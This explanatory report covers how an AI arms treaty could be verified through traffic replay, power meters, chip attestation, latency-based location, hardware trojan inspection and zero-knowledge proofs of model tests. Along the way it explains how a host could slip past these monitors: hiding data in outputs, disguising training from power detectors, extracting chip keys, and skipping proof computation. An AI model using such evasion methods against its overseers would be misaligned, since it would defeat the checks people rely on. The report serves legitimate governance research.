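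But the same share is more computation in a larger data centre. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 0.1% is the work of 100 chips, and in a cluster of a million it is the work of 1,000. If a treaty limits the amount of computation, inspectors have to catch a smaller share in a larger cluster, and the number of checks they need rises roughly in proportion to the cluster's size.

A few random checks would probably expose a very large hidden run. With the invented figures from Daley's case, 100,000 chips running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would be 16% of that. If each record stood for the same amount of work and the host covered the gap with false ones, 19 checks would have a 96% chance of catching the deception. Random checks are much worse at catching a single event. If one record in a billion were false, 3,200 checks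 would almost certainly miss it, so the parties would also need rules on what a record may contain.

Genuine replays can also fail by accident. If one in a thousand does, 3,200 checks will produce about three failures, the same number as if the host had falsified one record in a thousand. The inspector could not tell accident from falsification without looking further into the host's work.

### Getting the same answer twice

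A hash changes completely if a single bit changes, so a replay has to reproduce the original answer exactly. Replays on AI chips often fail to do this because the chips round their results after every step.

A machine that keeps only three digits can get different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A chip splits long sums among thousands of circuits, and different chips split them differently. The resulting differences are tiny but can change which word a model picks next.

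Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems can already reproduce an answer bit for bit if the chip, the software and the grouping of customers' requests stay the same. They also cite software published by the Chinese company DeepSeek that is supposed to do this in a large commercial model with little loss of speed. The host would have to record those conditions for every answer, and the sealed facility would need matching equipment.

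The inspector could also accept an approximate match. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that scores how well each recorded token fits the declared model, then averages the scores over many tokens, since one token usually reveals too little. This allows for ordinary differences between machines, but any tolerance also lets a dishonest host hide some information in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest gap left at the gateway, and they expect it to shrink as replay becomes more exact.

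Nobody has yet built and tested the whole system, but many of its components are in use elsewhere. The German stock exchange, for instance, uses similar taps on its traffic because financial regulators require complete, time-stamped records. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They also want specialists in computer and physical security to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

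### Replaying a training run

This method suits answering questions because each question and answer is a small, separate piece of work that crosses the data centre's boundary. During training, thousands of chips continuously exchange adjustments to the model inside the data centre, and little needs to leave until the weights are finished. A tap at the entrance might catch the finished weights leaving, but it would not show the training. Cankaya and colleagues are also working on taps for the internal network.

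Training is also harder to replay. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the sealed facility needs an exact copy of the model from the start of the step it is checking, and then has to repeat work that many chips did together. If one step keeps 100,000 chips busy for ten seconds, a facility with 100 equally efficient chips would need 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to repeat it. Nineteen checks would take a little over two days, and 3,200 would take about a year.

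Researchers have shown that replay works on a small scale. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step on a different type of chip and get exactly the same bits. They made every machine add numbers in the same order and draw the same random numbers, which made training slower. They also kept the order of the training data the same regardless of how many machines were running. Because their aim was openness, they published the weights, the data and the intermediate copies of the model. A government would keep these secret, but it could use the same methods to make its own training repeatable in a sealed facility.

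Recording the training need not slow it much. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) keep a signed chain of records with a fingerprint of the model at every step, and replay randomly chosen steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, this took up to 19% more time and 11% more memory. However, their practical version relies on a protected program on the trainer's own computer, which they assume the trainer cannot alter or imitate. That assumption may be reasonable for a public ranking of research models, the system's intended use, but a rival government would not want to rely on it.

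Checks can also cover fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a little more training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested this on a model with 7 billion weights. The trainer sealed its records before ten steps were chosen at random. The auditor replayed 34 steps in all, confirming seven of the chosen steps and rejecting the eighth. The test took a little over six minutes.

*OVIG* (2026) divides a run into intervals and replays a whole interval at a time, so longer intervals mean fewer copies of the model to store but more work for each check. It too needs a tolerance, because honest replays on different devices can differ slightly.

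The largest of these models has 7 billion weights, and a leading model may have hundreds of times as many. A successful replay also does not prove that the host trained nothing else. The inspector still has to add up the declared work to see how much of the data centre's capacity is left over. Whether the declared work was permitted and what the resulting model can do are separate questions.

### Counting chips, limiting bandwidth and metering power

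Simpler methods could do part of the job, and some of them expose less.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What the host exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The most the site could do | Its capacity and location | Says nothing about the work |
| Limiting bandwidth | That groups of chips can't easily train together | The layout of its network | Training methods that need less communication |
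| Metering power | Whether the chips seem to be training | Patterns in its workload | Poor at measuring the amount of work |
| Tap and replay | Whether random records are genuine | Records and weights, inside a sealed facility | Nobody has built it |

Counting chips is the easiest method to start. The count also matters for every other method, because the inspector needs a total to subtract the declared work from.

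With the same invented figures, a data centre with 20,000 chips has 1.8 million chip-days in a 90-day period, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.45 million. If the inspector can account for 1.6 million, the remaining 200,000 are far too few for such a run. But eight data centres with 200,000 unexplained chip-days each would together have enough, provided the host can train one model across all of them.

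Billing records and usage logs can help with the subtraction. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use them to report every customer's total computation to the US export-control agency twice a year. This might work well for companies that fear losing their licences. In a treaty between rivals, however, the suspected party would compile the records, so the inspector would need replays to check them.

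A bandwidth limit restricts how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. If each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second, and each token takes 4 bytes to send, the group needs about 8 million bits a second to send out its answers. To train a model with a trillion weights alongside other groups, it would have to repeatedly exchange adjustments for the whole model. At one byte per weight, each exchange over a connection of 10 million bits a second would take about nine days.

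This method reveals very little because the inspector checks only the cables and never looks at the code. It would work less well if developers found ways to train with fewer exchanges, which several research groups are trying to do for ordinary commercial reasons. It also would not stop one group of chips from training a small model by itself, and it would interfere with legitimate services that send video.

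Power meters could distinguish training from inference because the two draw electricity in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip, recorded the chip doing permitted work, and used software to flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in several ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours.

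The method depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. When the host had interfered with the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. A stored warhead template has the same weakness. The inspector would have to supervise the recording closely, and would therefore be near the chips while they did the host's real work. Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model, and did not test a host that kept adjusting its disguise to the detector.

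A treaty would more likely allow a meter on the building's main supply, where no inspector has to go near the chips. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication, typically about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, calculated that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% rate of false alarms. Against the most effective disguise they tried, the meter still detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small trials, runs using that disguise needed roughly two to four times as much computation to train equally well.

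These results came from simulated data, and other jobs with a similar rhythm also set off the detector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the related point that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from heavy scientific computing such as climate simulation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly constrain estimates of how much computation took place. A meter is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for the inspector's subtraction.

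Sensor readings can also reveal secrets. In earlier experiments, observers worked out a model's design from the magnetic field of the chip running it. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 readings a second, and a host could reasonably wonder what else a rival's analysts might find in them. Two readings a second from the whole building would reveal much less. The parties to an AI treaty could therefore limit how often a meter takes readings, much as the two sides at Votkinsk limited the X-ray image.

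The methods work best together. A count and a bandwidth limit need no access to the host's work, and a meter on the main supply could show inspectors when to ask for replays. Chips could also keep records of their own work, if both sides trusted the chips.

### Data centres that nobody declared

None of this helps with a data centre the inspectors don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the effort had gone into monitoring known sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

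They report that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speeds in the earlier examples, 10,000 chips would need about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations. So today's satellites could probably find a site built to cross that threshold quickly. If the threshold were cut to a tenth, though, much smaller sites could cross it just as quickly, and satellites might miss them.

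Public information fills some of the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking just for large ones. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Governments can do better because they have informants, customs records and access to company accounts.

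Spending may be the best clue when a host spreads its training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost roughly $441 million under the rules of one proposed treaty. Purchases of that size are hard to hide from financial investigators. Finding one site could also lead inspectors to the others. But with some methods, training can continue after a site is lost, so inspectors would do better to visit several at once.

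Chip manufacturing offers a more reliable point of control. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The longer governments wait to start tracking, the more chips that search would have to cover.

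## Would a state trust verification chips that its rival designed?

Taps and meters monitor AI chips from outside. The chips could also report their own activity, giving inspectors a closer view. But most of the leading AI chips come from American companies, above all Nvidia, so under an agreement between Washington and Beijing, both sides would rely on equipment that one side's companies had designed.

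### How a chip signs a statement

Some AI chips already contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields data from the machine's operator and signs a statement identifying the code it ran. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, liken it to a black box that releases only what its program allows. Each result comes with a certificate that ties it to that program.

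A certificate that an agreed program produced a given output could serve as an information barrier. Suppose the two sides agree on a program that reads a data centre's training log and prints only whether any run passed 10²⁶ operations. The host feeds in the log. If no run passed that threshold, the inspector receives "no" and a certificate that the agreed program produced that answer.

The certificate does not cover the log itself. Allen and colleagues point out that a trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. A host could likewise give the program a log that omits the largest run. To prevent this, the chip would have to measure its own work.

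Each chip signs with a private key, a secret number stored on the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The manufacturer uses a master key, called the root key, to vouch that a key belongs to a real chip and not to software imitating one.

Nvidia describes how this works in its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Software on the server requests measurements of the chip's configuration, and the chip signs them. A second Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but not what a customer trained on it. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust Nvidia, because Nvidia supplies the root key, the expected values and the service that compares them.

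### Timing the reply

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no message travels faster. If a server sends a question and times the answer, the chip can be no further away than

*d* ≤ 300 × (*t* − *s*) / 2

where *d* is the distance in kilometres, *t* is the total time in milliseconds and *s* is the shortest time in which the chip can sign. Dividing by two allows for the journey in both directions.

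Suppose a server in Singapore gets the chip's answer after 5 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign it. The chip must then be within 600 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds plus the time to sign. The real distance is usually well below the limit, because light travels at only about 200 kilometres a millisecond in glass fibre and cables seldom run straight.

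The question contains a random number, so the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance. Using a computer in Malaysia to forward the question to a chip in Shanghai would not help either, because the message would still have to travel to Shanghai and back. The owner can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer, unless someone extracts the chip's private key and installs it in the computer in Malaysia.

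Borders are harder. Each unexplained millisecond is worth 150 kilometres, and Hanoi is less than 200 from China.

An arms agreement would need much finer measurements than an export ban. A server in Tokyo could show that a chip was within 2,100 kilometres, which is consistent with its being in Beijing, but that circle also includes Shanghai and all of Korea. If a host moved chips from a declared data centre to a hidden one 50 kilometres away, the reply would take only a third of a millisecond longer. To detect the move, the inspector would probably need her own timing device close to the building, which would require permission to install equipment on the rival's territory.

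### One root key, two governments

If the United States and China both used chips from the same American company, American inspectors might reasonably trust a signed statement from a Chinese data centre, provided the owner had not broken into the chip. Chinese inspectors would have much less reason to trust one from an American data centre, because the US government could press the company to certify keys for chips that did not exist, or for software that gave false reports.

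Two root keys would reduce this problem. Representatives of both governments could watch while each chip received its private key, and each government could then certify the key. If inspectors accepted only statements with both certificates, neither government alone could pass off a fictitious chip as real. But the maker might still have hidden a circuit that leaks the private key or the customer's data.

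### Looking for hidden circuits

Engineers build chips from a library of small standard blocks called cells, each of which performs one simple operation. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, compared electron microscope images of cells from four generations of chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every generation they found pairs of cells that looked the same, or nearly the same, but performed different operations, in most cases opposite ones. For example, one cell outputs a 1 when its two inputs match, while its lookalike outputs a 1 when they differ.

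Someone at the factory could change what a chip does by swapping one part of its circuit for another that looks the same. Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to design a working backdoor for a small open-source processor, which lets an attacker gain powers that the system should withhold. Of the chips they studied, those with the smallest features had the worst problem. The study did not cover today's AI chips, but their features are much smaller still, so they are probably no easier to check.

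Microscope inspection also destroys the chip and requires expensive equipment and many hours of work, so examiners can check only a sample. If a factory had altered one chip in a hundred, examiners would have to destroy 299 chips to have a 95% chance of including an altered one, and they might still not recognise it.

Better microscopes would help only partly. Some methods can show differences in the chemical treatment of the silicon that ordinary images miss, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and difficult to use on a whole chip. They recommend identifying the look-alike cells beforehand and designing sensitive chips without them, which makes the chips only slightly larger or slower. This advice is useful for a small chip made specially for verification, but it doesn't help with the AI chips already in data centres.

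Their study assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory, and it considers only swapped cells. They concede that no practical defence exists against a factory that can change anything. Beijing would also have to worry about the designer. Comparing a chip with its plans would not reveal a function hidden in the plans themselves, so Chinese experts would have to understand the whole design, which in Nvidia's H100 includes 80 billion transistors.

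### Chips held by the party they report on

The inspector also has reason to worry, because the host may own the chips for years. It can open them in a laboratory, probe the circuits and try to extract the keys. If every chip has its own key, a host that wants to fake the location of 1,000 chips must extract 1,000 keys. A flaw in the software that all the chips share would be far worse, because a host that found it could defeat every chip.

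Samar Ansari, a computer scientist, argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chips for governance should be required to be tamper-evident, like the equipment nuclear inspectors use, rather than completely tamper-proof. Someone can cut the seal on a nuclear container, but the next inspector will see that it was cut. This is a sensible standard for an agreement between states, since a host that expects to be caught may not try. But inspectors would still have to check the seals, so the chips would reduce the number of visits to a data centre without replacing them.

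### The dispute over the H20

China has already voiced this kind of suspicion about an American chip. At the end of July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip it had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the regulator accused Nvidia of building in extensive tracking and kill switches, which could disable a chip remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes the summons more cautiously, as a response to concerns about possible "tracking and positioning" functions.

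Nvidia replied within days, in English and Chinese. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that Nvidia's chips had any such functions and argued that they never should. The company cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it that others could exploit, and public confidence suffered. Nvidia also rejected a comparison with the feature that finds a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use it.

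A denial could not settle the matter, since a company that had hidden a function would also deny it. Beijing had better evidence of American intentions. In May 2025, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required that, within 180 days of its becoming law, exported AI chips include a way to show they had not been diverted. Chinese officials could therefore expect a tracker in the H20's successors even if they found none in the H20. They may also have had a commercial motive, because customers who gave up on Nvidia might buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips.

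### The Chip Security Act

The bill has since become milder. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal training, quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism could be hardware, software, or a periodic audit of the buyer's site. Exporters would have to report any sign of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm. Stronger mechanisms might follow, but perhaps not until four years after the law took effect.

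Rehman argues that audits should be random, because a buyer who knows the date can bring the chips back beforehand. She also wants Commerce to record where every exported chip goes, partly because those records could help verify a later treaty. The bill makes this record-keeping optional.

The chip industry thinks the bill goes too far. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection applies less to the March text, which calls only for feasible techniques and accepts audits.

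His other argument is better. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China to improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. If foreign buyers avoid American chips in the same way, fewer and fewer of the chips that matter will have the security mechanism. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, though export controls and Chinese policy would explain much of that increase even without a tracking law.

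By early December 2026 Congress had not decided whether to pass the bill. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*), and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final text (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee also endorsed adding chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). The White House had commented on related bills without endorsing them. The head of an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards told Marketplace that at least a couple of the chip measures had up to a 65% chance of passing (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*,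 2026).

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced the monitoring service that became Fleet Intelligence, stressing that installation was optional, that the service could read data but not change anything, and that the chips contained no tracking hardware. On 30 November 2026, without waiting for the law, the company made the service compulsory for some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that they must use it to show which chips they have, and where, when the US Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

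That day the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers reportedly found in Shanghai, containing advanced Nvidia chips, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The article also cites TechCrunch's caution that the software cannot find smuggled chips by itself. A smuggler would not install it. But the software might still help an auditor notice missing chips. If a company had bought 5,000 chips and could show only 4,200, the auditor could ask what had happened to the other 800.

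The service covers just over 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Signed checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, which excludes the H20 and the more powerful H200, which Washington agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service uses communication delays to judge location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how auditors will check it, or when the requirement begins. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has announced no penalties.

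It is also unclear who sees the data. TechCrunch reported that the service does not give data directly to Nvidia. Nvidia says the software sends readings, including each chip's power use, workload and memory traffic, to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The two accounts may be compatible if Nvidia's staff do not look at individual customers' records, but a rival government would not rely on that. Daley feared that an analyst could use readings like these, collected over months, to work out a laboratory's schedule. Nvidia has published the software's code, so a customer can check what it sends, but the code does not show what the chip's own circuits do.

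Beijing has repeatedly denounced the American chip bills as attempts to weaponize trade and technology. After Nvidia's chief executive told a House hearing that some chips had reached China, the foreign ministry said on 3 December that it did not know the details and that its position had not changed, according to Hindustan Times' *China says ‘not aware of specifics’*. The ministry was commenting on the smuggling, not the tracking service.

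The bill and Nvidia's requirement are one-sided, unlike verification under an arms agreement. The United States decides which chips to track and reads the results, with the aim of keeping the chips away from China, and China gets no view of American data centres in return. When the superpowers used neutron detectors at missile bases, both had signed the rules, and the Soviet side had thirty days to examine a detector for hidden functions. Rehman may be right that export records would help a later treaty. But a country that first encountered reporting chips as a tool for restricting it will be harder to persuade that the same chips can serve both sides.

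### Chips that both sides could examine

Ansari describes three ways to build a meter that counts a chip's operations. The cheapest would adapt counters that chips like the H100 already have. Engineers designed these to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined cheat. It could still suit domestic rules for cooperative companies.

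Another proposal is to scatter about 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Each block would hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and the chip would need a new signed licence to continue. Their number would make them hard to disable all at once, though each is exposed on the chip's surface.

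Whoever signs the licences could stop the chip by refusing to renew them, so Beijing's accusation about the H20 would be true of this chip. Requiring both governments' signatures would not help much, since either could then shut down the other's data centres. A meter that only reports seems much easier to accept in a treaty.

The third design, FlexHEG (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, so it could count operations and apply whatever rules the parties had agreed on. FlexHEG's supporters recommend starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two designs for small security chips that are open for anyone to study.

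An open design would answer part of the objection to a rival's chip. Experts from both countries could read the plans, leave out the look-alike cells and have the processor made with older, larger features that are easier to check under a microscope. Each government could certify the processor's key. The design of the AI chip beside it could stay secret, as long as everything that chip sent out went through the processor. This resembles the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for a whole data centre, but it is much smaller and relies on one processor that both sides would have to trust.

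That processor is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip. The parties would also need to agree on a factory, which might be the hardest part because TSMC is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Another factory could make a guarantee processor with older circuits, but someone would still have to seal it into a package with the AI chip.

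No working prototype of an on-chip meter exists, according to the literature Ansari reviewed. By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology and another four years to get it into enough data centres. If they started at the end of 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that the concentration of chipmaking in a few companies, which makes such a scheme possible, may not last that long. If Huawei keeps growing, American inspectors will have to decide whether to believe statements signed with a root key held in China.

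## Can a model be tested without handing over its weights?

Counting chips and replaying their work can show how much computation a host used and whether its declared jobs were genuine, but not what the finished model can do. A government might care less about the size of a training run than about whether the model can plan a cyberattack or explain how to make a nerve agent. An agreement could require both sides to test their models. The inspector would then need assurance about a model that the host will not let her copy or examine.

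An inspector might want to confirm that a model is the one the host declared, that it passed an agreed test, and that no forbidden data or method went into its training. Each claim needs different evidence, and the host could satisfy her on one while deceiving her on another.

Researchers have proposed several ways to test a model without handing over its weights. One is to load the weights into a sealed facility that releases only a verdict. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes securing such a facility by repeating the calculations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. Another is an attested test, in which a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, runs the test and signs the result. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host's own computers run the test and produce a mathematical proof that the result is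 correct, so neither side has to trust a chip.

| Claim | Sealed facility | Attested test | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the declared model | Computers hash the weights and compare | The chip signs a hash of the weights | The proof is tied to a commitment to the weights |
| It passed the agreed test | Any test, if both sides trust the room | Any test, if both sides trust the chip | Tests that a program can mark |
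| Nothing forbidden went into it | Replay of random training steps and a search of the data | The chip must have recorded the training | About a thousand times slower than the training itself |

The attested test is the closest to everyday use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design for an auditor and a company that don't trust each other. Both load their files into protected hardware, which runs the test and signs the result for a public register. If rival governments used it, the same doubts about who made the chip and how well it resists tampering would apply.

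### One test from start to finish

Suppose two governments agree on a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about chemical weapons. A model passes if it answers no more than 200 correctly, so a pass means it knows little. The test takes place in a sealed facility in the host's country.

The host first hashes the weights file and gives the inspector the hash, which commits the host to one model. Before hashing, the host should add a secret random number to the file. Otherwise, a spy who had stolen what might be the same weights could hash her copy and compare the hashes to learn whether it was genuine.

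The inspector then hands over a hash of her questions, which prevents her from changing them later. The host has already committed to a model, so it cannot retrain that model on the questions.

Both sides bring their files to the facility, where the computers check them against the two hashes. The model answers the questions, and a marking program that both sides have read counts the correct answers. A lamp outside the room turns green if there are 200 or fewer and red if there are more. Both sides then watch someone erase or destroy the computers' memory.

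Months later, the inspector wants to know whether the host is still using that model. She asks the host to regenerate a few answers from the data centre's traffic records inside the facility. The computers there also hash the weights again, together with the secret random number. If the hash matches the one from the test and the regenerated answers match the records, the model that passed the test is the one that served those customers.

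The host might worry that the questions are unfair or test something outside the agreement, but it can't read them beforehand without spoiling the test. One remedy is for the inspector to bring five sealed sets, let the host open any four, and use the fifth. If one set was dishonest, it would have only a one in five chance of being used. Each test uses up four extra sets of questions.

### What each side could still lose

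The inspector's test questions are secret too, because a good question about nerve agents may reveal what the inspector's own weapons scientists know. If the questions leaked, the host could also train its next model to answer those particular ones wrong.

The host risks revealing how capable its model is. The pass/fail lamp gives the inspector at most one bit of information per test. An exact score out of 1,000 would give her almost ten bits, and a list of the questions the model answered correctly could give her up to 1,000. Repeating the test with different pass marks would narrow down the score, just as changing the threshold would reveal a warhead's plutonium mass.

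A red lamp, which signals a failed test, is more damaging to the host than any of this. An inspector who sees a warhead pass an attribute test learns what the host has already declared, but if a model fails a test for cyberattack skills, she learns that her rival has a model with those skills, which may be the secret the host most wants to keep. A host that expected to fail would probably refuse the test, so the parties would have to treat a refusal as suspicious.

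The host would also want a record of everything that left the protected hardware. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system for commercial AI services that releases a user's data only after logging the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The logging added about 0.4% to the time AI agents took to finish their tasks. A host could use a similar log to check that only the agreed verdict had left. The system assumes that the company running it won't hide messages in the logged data for fear of leaving evidence, but a rival intelligence service might take that risk.

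### How a proof of a calculation works

A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Proof systems often check such sums with a method called sumcheck.

Suppose the host claims that four secret numbers add up to 10. The numbers are 3, 1, 4 and 2. It splits them into two pairs, which add up to 4 and 6, and sends the inspector the straight line that joins those totals:

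*g*(*t*) = 4 + 2*t*

She checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 4 + 6 = 10. Then she picks a random value of *t*, say 5, where the line gives 14. The host must combine the two pairs in the same way, taking 5 times the second pair minus 4 times the first. This gives 8 and 6, which add up to 14. The list has shrunk from four numbers to two. Another round would leave one number, which the host would prove is consistent with a commitment it made at the start.

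If the host had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a different line. Two different lines cross at most once, so they would almost certainly differ at a random value drawn from a huge range, and a later round would expose the lie. The method needs about 30 rounds for a sum of a billion terms. In this simple form the messages reveal some information about the numbers, so a zero-knowledge version disguises the messages with random values.

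Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain why such proofs are slow to produce. The proof has to cover every intermediate value in the computation, and these far outnumber the weights. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights took about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The prover also does exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas AI chips are fast at rounded arithmetic.

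### What proofs cost now

The table gives costs as each system's developers reported them. Their hardware and settings differ, so they are only a rough guide.

| System | Largest model | Reported cost | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | An older and slower system |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Not zero-knowledge |
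| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts | Maximum of eight tokens |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens a second | By default, each proof checks one token of the answer |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | Two to four minutes per fine-tuning step | About a thousand times slower than the step |

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that proving a request of 4,096 tokens on one chip costs 6.4 cents. A test of 1,000 questions that long would take about 26 hours and cost $64. But a host could not safely use Sable on secret weights, because each proof reveals a little about them. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal them, so at one proof per question, the host could take this test about twenty times before the weights leaked.

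FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic developed, does hide the weights. Solberg describes it as a rival system that proves the answers of Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model. Each proof covers up to 1,024 tokens of text and, by default, the single token that follows. This suits a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one letter. At FlashProve's reported speed, one chip could prove the answers to the 1,000 questions in about two and a half hours. A test in which the model worked on a task for hours and wrote long answers would be much harder to prove.

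Proving only part of a calculation saves time but leaves gaps. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proved two fixed parts of a calculation and three chosen at random from the other 161. If the host had falsified one of those 161 parts, the random checks would have had about a 2% chance of finding it. If it had falsified half of them, the chance of finding at least one would have been almost 88%.

Developers' figures can also make a system look faster than it does in other tests. The developers of DeepProve reported up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the same prover took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest GPT-2, or about nine a minute. Much of the difference probably comes from fixed costs, since 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as 4.

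Most proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one customers use, because engineers first have to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's converted version produced the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. For two newer models, though, the converted version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A difference that small would matter only for a model close to the pass mark.

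In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to prove answers from the original model instead. The proof checks random pieces of the calculation and allows for normal rounding. But with the default settings, a host could skip almost half of the calculation every time and still be accepted. Catching a host that skipped a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of the default 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. The largest model for which he reports a complete proof has 0.6 billion weights.

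### Proving what went into the training

To verify that nothing forbidden went into a model, the inspector needs evidence about months of work, not just one test. The host could commit to its training data, let a program in the sealed facility search the data for forbidden material, and prove that it trained the model on that data and nothing else.

Proving every step of training is not feasible. If a proof takes a thousand times as much computation as the training itself, proving a 90-day run would take about 246 years on the same chips. VeriLoRA's figures also come from fine-tuning, in which only a small added part of the model changes. Replaying random steps, as in the earlier tests on small models, takes much less computation but could easily miss a short burst of forbidden training.

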